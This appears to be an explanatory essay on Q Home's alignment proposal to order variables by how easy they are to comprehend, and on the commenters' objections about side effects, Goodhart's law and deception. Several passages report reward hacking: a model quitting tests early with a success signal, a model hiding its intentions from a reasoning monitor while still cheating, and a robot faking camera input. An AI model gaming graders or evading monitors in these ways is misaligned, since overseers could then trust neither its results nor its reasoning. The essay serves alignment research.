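The player can tell the two counts apart by changing one at a time. Writing 9 into the displayed count makes the screen show 9, but the character still has four lives. Writing 9 into the actual count gives the character nine lives, and the screen soon shows 9 as well. So the extra rule is to keep the surviving variable that causes the others to change. Predictive power gives the same answer once the two counts disagree, because only the actual count predicts when the game will end.

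*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* requires later models in the sequence to predict more and, in a passage on interpretability, assumes that people can find out whether a harder variable causes an easier one. The memory-scanner example uses neither idea. The causal rule also needs the filter, because the actual count has its own causes, such as the player's mistakes and the electric charges in the console, and a rule that only looked for causes would never stop.

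Q Home came close to stating the combined rule in a discussion with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another commenter. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested formalizing the principle with the Kolmogorov structure function, part of a theory that describes data by specifying a set of possible strings and then pointing to the actual one. Q Home objected that this doesn't address the inner structure of the programs that generate such sets, where a real dog or diamond would have to be found. Q Home instead suggested starting with a simple program that describes dog-shaped pixels, then looking for a similarly structured program that describes valuable physical objects causing those pixels. Q Home argued that if no such program exists, the objects don't exist either.

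Much still depends on what "valuable" and "physical" mean. A photograph of a dog placed in front of the camera is also a physical object that causes dog-shaped pixels. A model that predicts well would distinguish the photograph from a real dog, which barks and leaves the room, but the AI also needs a reason to treat the dog as the right cause. Q Home says this step isn't obvious and requires analysing basic properties of human values.

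### Do other minds need the same concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If that's true, an AI may already have the concept of a diamond, and engineers would only have to find it. *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on John Wentworth's research, illustrates the idea with a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules magnify uncertainty about their speeds until the only useful information left is quantities such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to predict the gas's behavior from the same few numbers.

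Q Home's argument doesn't depend on the hypothesis being true. Even if only humans had the concept of a diamond, diamonds would have a fairly simple definition, because people could only form the concept around things simple enough for them. Q Home imagines an AI with a mechanical hand. Some minds might not learn the concept "objects that are easy to manipulate with the hand", but it should come naturally to this AI, because moving such objects is one of the simplest things it can do. Engineers could then give the AI concepts it shares with humans by having it interpret the world through simple actions.

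This seems to be an advantage for everyday objects. In the comments on *The Plan*, one reader argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how a particular mind works, so an AI might not find them natural. Q Home can accept that. But Q Home's approach needs someone to write down the limits of human comprehension and build them into the AI, while Wentworth hopes that an AI will learn the relevant concepts from the world.

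Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that humans and an AI would share one scale of simplicity. What counts as simple depends on the language of description, so a plan could be simple in the AI's internal language and complicated in a human's. Q Home replied that there are several scales, all shared, and that the AI can start from properties people definitely understand and gradually relax them. Starting there answers part of the objection, but only if the AI reasons in terms of those properties. Q Home was assuming an AI that forms its concepts in a special language with a built-in measure of complexity, which isn't how a trained neural network works.

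### Friendship, food and more exacting values

TsviBT objected that people's values are provisional and point to things they can't fully understand. A friend is another mind that can always surprise you, which is part of the point of friendship. Fun also involves going beyond what you already understand.

Q Home answered that people who seem to care about incomprehensible things really care about comprehensible properties of those things. Few players could want a game's random number generator to produce a particular value at a particular moment, but players could easily want it to keep working as it does now. Similarly, someone can want a friend to remain a person with their own thoughts without being able to predict any of those thoughts.

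This works well for protecting a friend, but it's less clear that it saves the principle, because everything people can refer to has some comprehensible property, if only that it exists. Q Home said the principle couldn't logically be false, since people can't form preferences about things they can't consider. But considering something is much easier than comprehending it, and if considering is enough, the principle excludes very little. TsviBT replied that Q Home was describing short-term implementations of values rather than the values themselves, and that values have to survive changes in a mind's basic concepts. Q Home thought this definition was too demanding for making an AI corrigible.

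Davidmanheim gave delicious food as a counterexample. For thousands of years people chose and improved what they ate without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. Q Home replied that "comprehend" means knowing how a thing usually behaves, not why. In this sense, a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms in a spear because he knows how the spear behaves. People can likewise want to keep the present connection between foods and tastes without knowing which chemicals are responsible.

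Davidmanheim disagreed, arguing that people don't comprehend what makes food good. They taste it, the brain's machinery produces a judgment, and they invent reasons afterwards. They also can't infer much about very different foods from their judgments of the ones they have tried. Q Home responded that this machinery could count as part of human comprehension, just as someone with an oracle that solves certain problems can solve those problems, even if the oracle's workings are opaque.

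With this definition, the food example no longer contradicts the claim that comprehension limits what people value. Hardly anything could, because whatever people value, some part of their brain must respond to it. But Q Home also claims that a few simple mathematical properties capture how easy a thing is to comprehend. The machinery that judges a meal or a song is very complicated, and smoothness and low speed don't describe it. Q Home concedes in the appendix that this contradicts the claim about simple properties, but denies that the contradiction is fatal.

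Q Home argues in defence that people remember exact experiences poorly, enjoy very different ones, can't access each other's, and have little control over their own. An AI should therefore need only a limited understanding of the machinery to respect current values. It shouldn't have to know what separates good films from bad ones to avoid killing everyone, seeking power or interfering with brains.

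That is probably right about films. It is less convincing about consciousness, another of Q Home's examples, because an AI told not to kill anyone has to know who counts as someone. Poor memory also doesn't make a value simple. People may be unable to describe the taste of bread precisely and still notice if an additive made all bread taste slightly worse. An AI could avoid this by leaving bread and people's brains alone, without understanding either, but then the ban on interference protects the value rather than the simple properties doing so. Q Home's broad definition of comprehension therefore preserves the principle but weakens the claim about simple properties. Q Home can still claim that simple properties identify enough of what people value for an AI to protect the rest, but the four observations about experience make this weaker claim plausible for some values only.

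TristanTrim asked about values that people don't have yet. A short equation generates the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endlessly intricate edges, and human values might likewise be simple to state but require infinite precision to satisfy. TristanTrim wanted a better mind, which would have more precise preferences, and might then want to improve again. So the values someone has today could be comprehensible and still include a wish to become a being that cares about incomprehensible things.

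Q Home replied that the principle only has to hold for current values, because some of today's concepts should be enough to make a limited AI safe, and added, "I'm not trying to dictate to anyone what they should care about." This is a good answer for a limited AI, because the wish to grow is itself a current value that people can understand, and the AI can respect it by not getting in the way. But TristanTrim suspected that wanting to have certain preferences later amounts to having them now. If so, an AI that preserved only the values people can spell out today would damage some values they already hold but can't spell out.

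## April 2025 to 2026: applying the principle to Goodhart's law, side effects and deception

If people care only about things that are fairly easy to optimize or comprehend, an AI that works entirely through such things should have fewer strange ways to do damage. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* applies this idea to side effects, Goodhart's law and deception. All three proposals rely on the ordering of variables from V1, the easiest, to Vn, the hardest that people can manage.

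### Painting cars pink

Suppose someone asks an AI to paint all cars pink. Some consequences are harmless, such as people noticing the new color. A crude rule against side effects would push the AI to prevent those too, perhaps by damaging people's eyesight. Under the same rule, an AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Q Home takes both examples from earlier writing on low-impact AI, which left open how to separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones.

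Q Home proposes accepting changes that easier variables explain and treating changes that only harder variables explain as undesirable by default. Spots of paint are easy to see and handle, so the AI may use paint, but it may not steer individual water droplets in the air to create a rainbow-like illusion of pink cars. A person's mood may change because they notice a pink car, but not because the car has a subliminal effect on the mind. The AI may also try to use few drops of paint, but it shouldn't try to minimize its effect on individual atoms.

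The rule handles the illusion well, but it can screen out only bizarre side effects. An AI could still paint the windscreens pink, which involves nothing more unusual than spots of paint but would stop drivers from seeing out. Something else has to rule out mundane side effects like this.

Q Home adds that easy variables sometimes contain hard ones. A chess player's thinking is hard to comprehend, but it affects the board only through simple moves. The flu does complicated things inside the body, but it spreads by breathing, talking, coughing and sneezing. Q Home suggests using this to look for unusual sources of complicated effects. For example, a change in someone's mind that didn't come through sight, touch or conversation might be worth investigating.

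Charlie Steiner doubted that humans and AIs share a scale of complexity. This matters here because steering droplets might be simple in the AI's internal language. Q Home expected that as the AI relaxed the simple properties, they would cover everything relevant to human values long before they reached the limits of what top physicists and mathematicians understand, since a good life rarely requires the latest physics.

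Steiner's second objection was that ease depends on existing technology. Pink paint is easy to use because an industry already makes it. An AI starting from nothing could probably learn to manipulate human minds before it could rebuild that industry's supply chain. But if the ordering takes existing technology into account, holograms and mind-hacking tools will also count as easy once they become cheap and common, and the AI will readily switch to them.

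Q Home answered with three cases:

- If a technology is as hard to comprehend as hacking a mind, the AI either shouldn't build it or should keep its complicated workings away from people. Making paint may take complex chemistry, but the chemistry can stay in the factory.
- If the technology is easier to comprehend but more expensive, people can let the AI spend the resources, which they should be controlling anyway.
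- If people have built something that affects them in complicated ways, such as drugs, that doesn't mean the AI should build similar things.

This separates how hard a technology is to understand from how much it costs, which answers part of the objection. But Q Home's definition of easy optimization depends on how simple the action is, and pressing a button on a mind-hacking device would be very simple. The device would be easy to optimize with but hard to comprehend, and Q Home doesn't state how the ordering handles such conflicts.

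Q Home also argued that technology can't have very deeply changed what people find easy while they were using it to pursue most of their fundamental values. Otherwise, life without technology would seem to lack most of what people value. That may be true of past technology, but an AI could introduce devices that people have never used to pursue their values.

Steiner warned that a fuzzy measure makes it easy to conclude that whatever people intended is also the easy option. The car examples may have this problem, because the acceptable method is obvious before anyone ranks paint and droplets. Q Home replied that the idea comes with a story about why it logically can't fail, or why its flaws should be easy to predict and fix, but agreed that it was too early to accept that story.

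### Stones, cameras and a program that quits early

Q Home's proposal for Goodhart's law starts from the observation that an agent can improve only so much by recombining actions and considerations of the same kind. To get substantially better, it has to take more complicated actions and consider things that are harder to comprehend. Q Home therefore suggests measuring how hard an AI is optimizing by placing its internal variables in the ordering.

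Q Home also makes the stronger claim that an agent using only easy variables can't game its objective unless something starts exploiting harder ones. Q Home says the agent can notice or stop that. The claim assumes that someone chose the objective with at least minimal competence and that the environment is somewhat stable.

Q Home's example is a superintelligent robot that has to put stones in a pile while cameras watch. Its official objective is for the cameras to see it collecting stones, but people want the pile itself. Collecting stones involves only easy variables, while hacking the cameras to fake the video involves much harder ones, so a robot that sticks to the easy variables should be safe. If another agent hacks the cameras, collecting real stones stops affecting the objective, and the robot can report the change. People could also permit harder methods in one place, for instance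 to hack an enemy's cameras and steal the enemy's stones, as long as the robot keeps those methods from spreading elsewhere.

The second example is a video game in which completion speed is supposed to measure skill. A player can cheat with glitches, and Q Home lists three signs of this, at least some of which should appear. The glitch may break the game's normal behaviour, such as by making the character abnormally fast. The player may do something that looks pointless without a more complicated model of the game, such as hitting a wall several times. Or a particular sequence of innocent moves may produce a result that the easy variables can't explain. A player can still become an expert while avoiding all three.

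But the robot could also hold up a large photograph of a stone pile in front of each camera. Moving a photograph is about as easy as moving a stone, and the photograph works for the same reason as the one of the strawberry.

A real case raises the same difficulty. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. The grader ran tests on the model's code, and the model exploited a bug that let the code quit with the signal for success before all the tests had run. Q Home doesn't discuss this case, but it is a fair test of the claim, because a beginner can understand a command that makes a program quit.

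One defence is that the grader failed the minimal competence condition. This is reasonable for one bug, but if every grader that is easy to cheat counts as incompetent, the claim becomes true by definition and engineers can't use it to decide which graders to trust. The stability condition doesn't help either, since the model exploited a bug that was already there.

Q Home could instead compare the command to hitting the wall. Quitting early makes no sense as a way to solve a programming problem, and only someone who knows about the grader can see the point of it. But this separates the cheat from honest work by whether it manipulates the grader or solves the problem, and either can be easy or hard. An honest solution may be much harder to understand than the command, so the strong claim fails here, at least if "easy" keeps its ordinary meaning.

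The robot's warning sign works better. Once the cameras are fake, real stones no longer affect the score. In the programming case, someone could delete the model's solution, keep the command that quits, and run the grader again. If the score stays the same, the solution wasn't producing it. This check doesn't require ranking any variables, although someone has to know which part of the code was supposed to solve the task.

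### Simple values and simple explanations

Q Home connects this argument to Shard Theory, which holds that training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard is active in certain situations. Writers in this tradition warn against building an agent that wants its plans to receive high evaluations. If the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, such an agent cares about the estimates, not the diamonds. Q Home restates the warning as advice to make agents value easy variables for their own sake, so that they won't manipulate harder ones to get a better evaluation.

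In Q Home's version of Shard Theory, agents learn to value easy variables early in training and are therefore unlikely to game their own values later. Q Home expects the April principle to hold for any agent whose intelligence and values develop gradually and who doesn't completely abandon its old values. In the programming case, however, a cheat can also be simple and a model can learn it during training, so an early, simple value isn't necessarily the intended one.

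Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to notice when a model produces a familiar result for an unfamiliar internal reason. For example, a security system might predict that a camera will show a diamond either because the diamond is in the vault or because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the method under attempts to predict when a new input will lead to extreme behaviour.

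Q Home restates it as splitting a model into increasingly structured versions, then finding the least structured version that explains the most training examples of something people care about. That version defines the relevant latent variables. Q Home considers this very similar to the April principle, but more ambitious, because it covers all possible models, and more abstract, because it doesn't use even the most basic properties of human values.

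Q Home similarly wants an AI that looks for explanations of its reward at several levels of intelligence and prefers the "simpler and dumber" ones. When trained to recognize dogs, a simple system may learn their shape and texture, while a superintelligent one may learn a detailed model of the training process and exploit it. But a system that knows only shape and texture will accept a photograph of a dog. The AI needs an explanation complex enough to rule out the photograph but not so complex that it describes the training process instead of dogs. A general preference for simplicity doesn't determine how simple the explanation should be.

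### From Einstein to the village idiot

The proposal against deception depends on two claims about models that use variables of different difficulty.

Claim A is that someone who understands only the easy variables can still learn what matters about the hard ones. They can find out which hard variable most resembles a familiar one and whether it causes the familiar one. They can also find out whether changing the hard variable would help or harm their values, whether the change is necessary, and whether the variable lies in a particular part of their world-model.

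Claim B is about a simple model that may describe things that don't exist. It should be possible to check automatically whether anything in a more realistic model corresponds to those things, or whether searching for a match would take too many resources.

Q Home illustrates claim A with a patient who knows nothing about the body. The patient can understand "something incomprehensible can kill you" and "changing it is necessary to avoid dying". If the doctor wants to change something without having considered whether it's necessary, the patient can tell that the doctor doesn't respect the patient's values. For claim B, the patient says that something keeps expanding below their chest, and the doctor knows whether any scientific explanation fits. The example shows that the patient can understand the important statements, but not that the patient can check whether the doctor is telling the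 truth. Claim A therefore also needs a way to get the answers without relying on the doctor's word.

The proposed method starts with Einstein, who represents an AI too complicated for people to understand. Engineers copy him and simplify the copy's brain slightly. The copy may turn out crazy, believing in things that don't exist, or "bizarre", believing in things that Einstein lacks the resources to check. The engineers discard such copies, which Claim B is supposed to detect. Claim A is supposed to reveal whether Einstein is deceiving an acceptable copy. The engineers then simplify that copy and repeat the process until they reach a village idiot, who represents an AI simple enough for people to check directly. Q Home concludes that if nobody in the chain can deceive the next person down, Einstein can't deceive the village idiot. This would solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

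Q Home assumes that translating these minds into models made of the ordered variables takes little computation, that Einstein's thinking requires nothing harder than Vn, and that producing an acceptable copy doesn't take forever. The checks also have to be extremely reliable. If each step preserved the truth 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of fifty steps would preserve it only about 60 percent of the time.

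An earlier proposal for eliciting latent knowledge was similar. Several entrants in a prize competition suggested training a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and keeping the differences between neighbouring reporters simple. The organizers mainly worried that two neighbouring predictors might work in fundamentally different ways. For example, one might represent objects by their positions and the next by sentences, where adding the word "not" changes the text only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

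Q Home thinks the April principle could be used to prove that such jumps don't happen, because the ordering has no large gaps. But the reason given for the lack of large gaps is that human values grew gradually out of simpler ones. It doesn't follow that an AI's ways of predicting the world form an equally smooth series.

Experiments by Baker and colleagues give some support to the idea of a weaker model checking a stronger one. The weaker model read the stronger model's written reasoning and was good at catching it cheating. But when the researchers also trained the stronger model to avoid reasoning that the weaker model flagged, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Q Home's method would need a translation that the stronger model can't learn to distort.

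TsviBT asked how anyone could tell that an AI was working through permitted concepts, since it might rebuild a forbidden concept in another form. Forbidding a concept without using it is harder still. Q Home answered that the AI's special language for concepts should make a harmful duplicate impossible.

TsviBT suspected a "shell game", because the simpler AI was supposed to judge the plans of a more complex one that could know things no human knew. Q Home gave the example of protecting a diamond. The simpler AI treats the diamond as a basic object, while the more complex one models the world as clouds of atoms. The ordering is supposed to identify the cloud that corresponds to the diamond. The simpler AI can then tell which plans would preserve that cloud, and whether a strange manipulation of it is necessary. Q Home admitted that checking for necessity is probably hard and might need another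 insight.

The scheme depends mostly on the second step. Without the April principle, that step only restates the problem of finding familiar objects in an unfamiliar model. TsviBT made a similar complaint about the whole scheme, saying that a special language for a useful AI was almost a restatement of the alignment problem. Q Home agreed, "more or less", but argued that the essay also describes the language's core principle and gives reasons why that principle should be enough. This makes the proposal more than a restatement, but nobody has written the language yet.

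Q Home also told TristanTrim that they didn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks. This is a serious limitation because modern AI systems are trained networks, and the claims about deception assume that someone can translate these networks into the ordered variables.

### A possible mathematical language

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's suggestion, the Kolmogorov structure function, would at least provide a precise measure of complexity. For a string of data x and a complexity limit α, it is

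$$h_x(\alpha)=\min\{\log_2|S|:\ x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}.$$

Here S is a finite set of strings containing x, |S| is the number of strings in it, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The function gives the number of bits needed to pick out x from the smallest such set that a program within the limit can describe.

For example, suppose x has 1,000 binary digits, of which 100 are ones in no obvious order. A very short program can describe the set of all strings of that length, and picking out x from that set takes 1,000 bits. A slightly longer program can describe the set of strings with exactly 100 ones, and picking out x then takes about 464 bits. As the limit on program length rises, more complicated descriptions capture more of the data's structure, much as Q Home's later models are supposed to predict more than the earlier ones.

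Q Home wanted a formal theory to provide a measure of complexity for different kinds of model and a way to find the same object in two models. Q Home thought the function might provide the measure. Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that the wider theory could provide a way to find the same object, because two descriptions can produce different sets that contain the same data.

Q Home illustrated the objection about inner structure with a long video of dogs. One program that describes a set containing the video might be a model of atomic physics, in which the dogs are stable clouds of atoms. The function doesn't locate those clouds, and neither does measuring how similar two videos are. Q Home is right, and the objection also clarifies what the ordering would have to add. Q Home asked Google's Gemini several times to search for research on models structured like the data they describe. The only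 interesting lead was agent-based models, which simulate many objects that follow rules.

### Reception and later questions

The commenter plex called the essay "actually pretty cool" and thought its reasoning might be or lead to a critical insight. They ranked it near the top of the research they had read by people they didn't already know. They also expected big challenges, including that the restriction would probably limit an AI's power a lot, since an AI confined to variables up to Vn couldn't use concepts beyond human reach. Q Home accepted that such an AI couldn't be arbitrarily smarter than people, but expected it to have at least human-level intelligence and to know things people don't.

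About six months after publication, the essay had 43 points on LessWrong and 13 on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research. TsviBT's first objection had 13 points, the most of any comment in the discussion, and plex's comment had 9.

In December 2025, Arb Research listed the essay under "Natural abstractions", in the "Ontology Identification" part of its survey. It is one of ten works there, alongside research by John Wentworth and David Lorell. The listing places the essay among work on a recognized problem, but it isn't an endorsement, since the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

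The two shortform comments that followed, on 11 May and 7 August 2025, received 20 and 13 points. The May comment scored higher than any full post by Q Home except the April essay.

By 2026, Q Home was asking what turns separate computations into understanding, or into a mind. In one thought experiment, a black box solves calculus problems. Someone who connects it to their brain can use it but still doesn't understand calculus, and even reading its code line by line may not be enough. Q Home suggests that understanding requires facts that help with a natural problem, general facts from which many others follow, and the ability to notice which general facts are missing. Q Home doesn't consider these conditions sufficient.

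This standard is stricter than the one in the April discussion, where Q Home counted the brain's opaque machinery for judging food and art as part of human comprehension. By the later standard, someone might be able to use that machinery without understanding what they are judging.

Q Home also proposes that every coherent mind needs a "mind center", a minimal computation that can check whether all the other computations are aligned. The reason is that even something much dumber than you can plot against you, which applies to parts of a brain as well as to people. For the same reason, a simpler model in the chain from Einstein to the village idiot isn't trustworthy just because it is simple, and people would still have to check the simplest one themselves.
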